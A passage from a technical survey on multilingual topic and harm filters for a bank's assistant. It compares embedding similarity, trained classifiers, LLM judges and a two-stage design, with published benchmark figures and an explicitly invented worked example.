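The study measured AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show that one threshold works for all translated queries. A single threshold is more likely to work with translation than without it, because the encoder receives only English. But translations can differ in style from what English speakers write, and one-word queries give the translator little context. The operator should tune the threshold on both translated and original English queries.

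Translation also adds delay and cost to every query that isn't in English. A small translation model may be cheap enough. An operator that translates with a large language model could instead use that model to judge the topic directly for a similar price.

### Classifiers trained to detect harm

As LionGuard 2 showed, a classifier trained on embeddings can work where a similarity threshold does not. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, applied the same idea to the internal states of a language model:

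1. They ran translated sentences through Llama 3.3 70B and computed, at each layer, almost the same measure as the cosine gap described earlier.
2. They chose the layer with the largest gap, layer 57 of 81.
3. They trained a small network to label prompts as harmful or harmless from the states at that layer. The training data was 2,800 English prompts and their translations.

Accuracy depended on the layer used, averaging 73.4% across four test sets with layer 57 and between 59% and 68% with three other layers.

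OmniGuard's accuracy averaged 86.4% across six multilingual test sets, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard, a much larger classifier trained on 17 languages. But four of the six sets must contain almost only harmful prompts, because a weaker classifier that flagged almost nothing had an accuracy near 0 on them. Like the export-control test, those four sets provide no evidence about false alarms.

The other two sets, in Thai and Ukrainian, contain many harmless texts as well, as do two English sets that Verma and colleagues translated into other languages. On these four sets, OmniGuard's accuracy was between 69% and 77%, and PolyGuard's was 1 to 3 points higher on each. OmniGuard is still attractive because it adds little computation. It reuses states that the language model computes anyway, and the step it adds was about 120 times faster than the fastest rival.

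When a classifier enforces a topic limit using a large model's internal states, the model must process each query before the classifier can judge it. Rejecting a query therefore saves only the computation needed to generate an answer, whereas a similarity filter can reject it before the model processes it. The classifier also can't be used with most commercial models, because they don't provide access to their internal states, and it is less accurate in languages the model handles poorly.

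*CREST* uses a separate classifier with about half a billion parameters. Its developers grouped 100 languages by how XLM-R represents them, trained the classifier on 13 languages chosen from these groups, and tested it on 11 others. The average F1 score was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the new languages.

These averages again include tests with only harmful prompts, where a classifier that flags too much scores well. On Aegis, which includes safe texts, F1 fell from 85.2 in English to 78.3 in Hausa and 78.0 in Icelandic. The non-English tests were also machine-translated. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which people wrote with local norms in mind, the same classifier scored 56.8.

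The grouping could still help a bank decide which languages to label first. A smaller CREST model trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 on six languages from the Indian group, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. For Assamese, training on Hindi worked almost as well as training on Assamese (83.9 versus 84.7).

Larger safety classifiers vary widely in how well they work across languages. On a translated test set of assistants' replies, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores of 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic for WildGuard, and 79.3 and 78.6 for a version of Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's similar scores in the two languages may not hold on other test sets. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that another version of it fell from 0.84 on translated prompts to 0.52 on toxic prompts collected in many languages. It also reports that several classifiers reach high precision by flagging too few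 prompts in languages other than English.

### Classifiers trained to detect off-topic queries

A bank can't directly use a harm classifier to keep its assistant on topic, because off-topic questions, such as ones about lentils, can be harmless. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, from researchers at Singapore's government technology agency, describes how to train one classifier for many topic limits. The classifier takes the assistant's instructions and the user's query as input and predicts whether the query falls outside those instructions. Developers can therefore use it for a new assistant by supplying that assistant's instructions, without retraining it.

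The researchers had no real queries before launch, so they asked GPT-4o to generate more than 2 million pairs of instructions and queries, and used a small part of them for training and testing. These are the results on 17,201 held-out pairs, where recall is the share of off-topic queries caught and precision is the share of refusals that were correct:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
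| Trained classifier reading both texts together | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained classifier using two embeddings | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Nearest of six examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The comparison puts similarity filters at a disadvantage. The cosine method compared each query with the assistant's instructions instead of with approved questions, and instructions may look nothing like a user's question. Its threshold was also very lenient. If half the queries were off topic, as the researchers intended, these figures mean that it refused only about 1.3% of the on-topic queries. A stricter threshold would have caught more off-topic queries.

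The trained classifiers had an advantage because their test data came from the same generator as their training data. They also did well on pairs from other language models, but real users may write differently. Each took about 0.03 seconds per query on an older graphics card, so speed is not an obstacle.

The researchers tested mainly in English, and both classifiers started from English models. An operator could repeat the method with a multilingual model and queries generated in each language, but the English results don't show how well that would work in Tamil. The generated Turkish messages in *PolyRoute* also show that a language model may not write in the language requested.

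### A language model as judge

The best multilingual evidence about topic limits comes from language models that receive the limit as an instruction. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants. They tested each with 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic exam questions, in English, Chinese and Hindi. These are some of the results, leaving aside queries disguised to look on topic:

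| Model | Accepted on topic: English | Chinese | Hindi | Refused off topic: English | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 69.7% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 79.2% | 71.1% | 94.2% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
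| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 70.6% | 49.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Both Qwen models meet the bank's limits of 5% false refusals and 10% false acceptances in all three languages, without separate tuning for each language. The other models do not meet these limits. Llama refuses fewer off-topic questions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Mistral refuses almost all off-topic questions in every language, but it also refuses half of the legitimate questions in Hindi.

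The test was easy in one respect, because multiple-choice exam questions look nothing like a customer's request. Queries close to the allowed topic would be harder. But the study dates from 2025, and current models probably do better. Lei and colleagues did not test any language that has little training text.

Harm detection results suggest caution about judging untranslated text in languages with little available text, at least with small models. In *Translate, then Detect*, Llama 3.1 8B judged toxicity more accurately after translation into English in six of the seven languages with the least text. An English classifier applied to the translations also outperformed Llama on the untranslated text in most of these languages.

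In Lei and colleagues' test, the assistant itself refused off-topic queries. This needs no separate program, but the operator pays for the large model to read each one and write a refusal. A separate judge, like OpenAI's check, can be a smaller, cheaper model. It still costs far more than an embedding and adds a delay unless it runs alongside the main model.

### Two-stage designs

The operator can combine methods so that the slower one runs on only some of the queries. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* suggests starting with a fast method based on embeddings and rechecking uncertain cases with a slower classifier. In such a design, the similarity filter has two cut-offs. It refuses queries below the lower one, accepts queries above the upper one and sends the rest to the classifier.

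This example uses the earlier encoder with the small language part, and all its numbers are invented for illustration. On-topic queries average 0.85 in English and 0.75 in Tamil, and off-topic queries average 0.60 and 0.50. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, and 80% of queries are on topic. The second stage is a language model that costs 100 times as much to run as a similarity check. On the uncertain queries, it wrongly refuses 5% of those on topic and wrongly accepts 10% of those off topic, in both languages.

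With cut-offs of 0.66 and 0.79, the filter settles 78% of English queries by itself and makes the wrong decision on about 0.9% of each kind. The table shows the results for the whole system, with the cost in units of one similarity check:

| Language and cut-offs | False refusals | False acceptances | Sent to the judge | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 0.66 and 0.79 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 22% | 22,800 |
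| Tamil, 0.66 and 0.79 | 15.8% | 0.2% | 45% | 46,300 |
| Tamil, 0.56 and 0.69 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 22% | 22,800 |
| Tamil, upper cut-off of 0.79 only | 3.5% | 10.0% | 75% | 76,300 |

Sending every query to the judge would use 100,000 units. The two-stage design saves more than three-quarters of this in English. A similarity filter alone, with a threshold of 0.725, would use only 1,000 units, but it would make each kind of error 5.9% of the time in English and refuse 38% of on-topic queries in Tamil.

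With the English cut-offs, the two-stage system still refuses nearly one in six on-topic Tamil queries. Most of these errors happen in the first stage, where 13% of on-topic queries score below 0.66. These queries never reach the judge, so a better judge wouldn't prevent the errors. The cut-offs for clear cases therefore depend on the language, and the bank needs Tamil queries to set them for Tamil.

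If the bank has no Tamil queries yet, it can drop the lower cut-off for Tamil, as in the last row. The filter then accepts the highest-scoring queries and sends the rest to the judge. False refusals fall to 3.5%, but the cost is more than three times that for English. The 10% false acceptance rate is probably an overestimate, because the judge now also sees obvious cases such as the lentil question. This fallback assumes that off-topic Tamil queries don't score higher than off-topic English ones. The bank should check this on some unrelated Tamil texts, since LaBSE gave unrelated texts higher scores in some language pairs than in English.

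Weaker separation between on-topic and off-topic queries mainly raises the cost. Suppose their average similarity scores in Tamil are 0.10 apart instead of 0.25, and the bank sets Tamil cut-offs that again misjudge 0.9% of each kind. The filter must then send 86% of Tamil queries to the judge. With the same judge, the system has a false refusal rate of 5.2% and a false acceptance rate of 9.5%, close to the bank's limits, but it costs 87,100 units per 1,000 queries. At that cost, the bank could send every Tamil query to the judge and keep the similarity filter for the languages in which it works.
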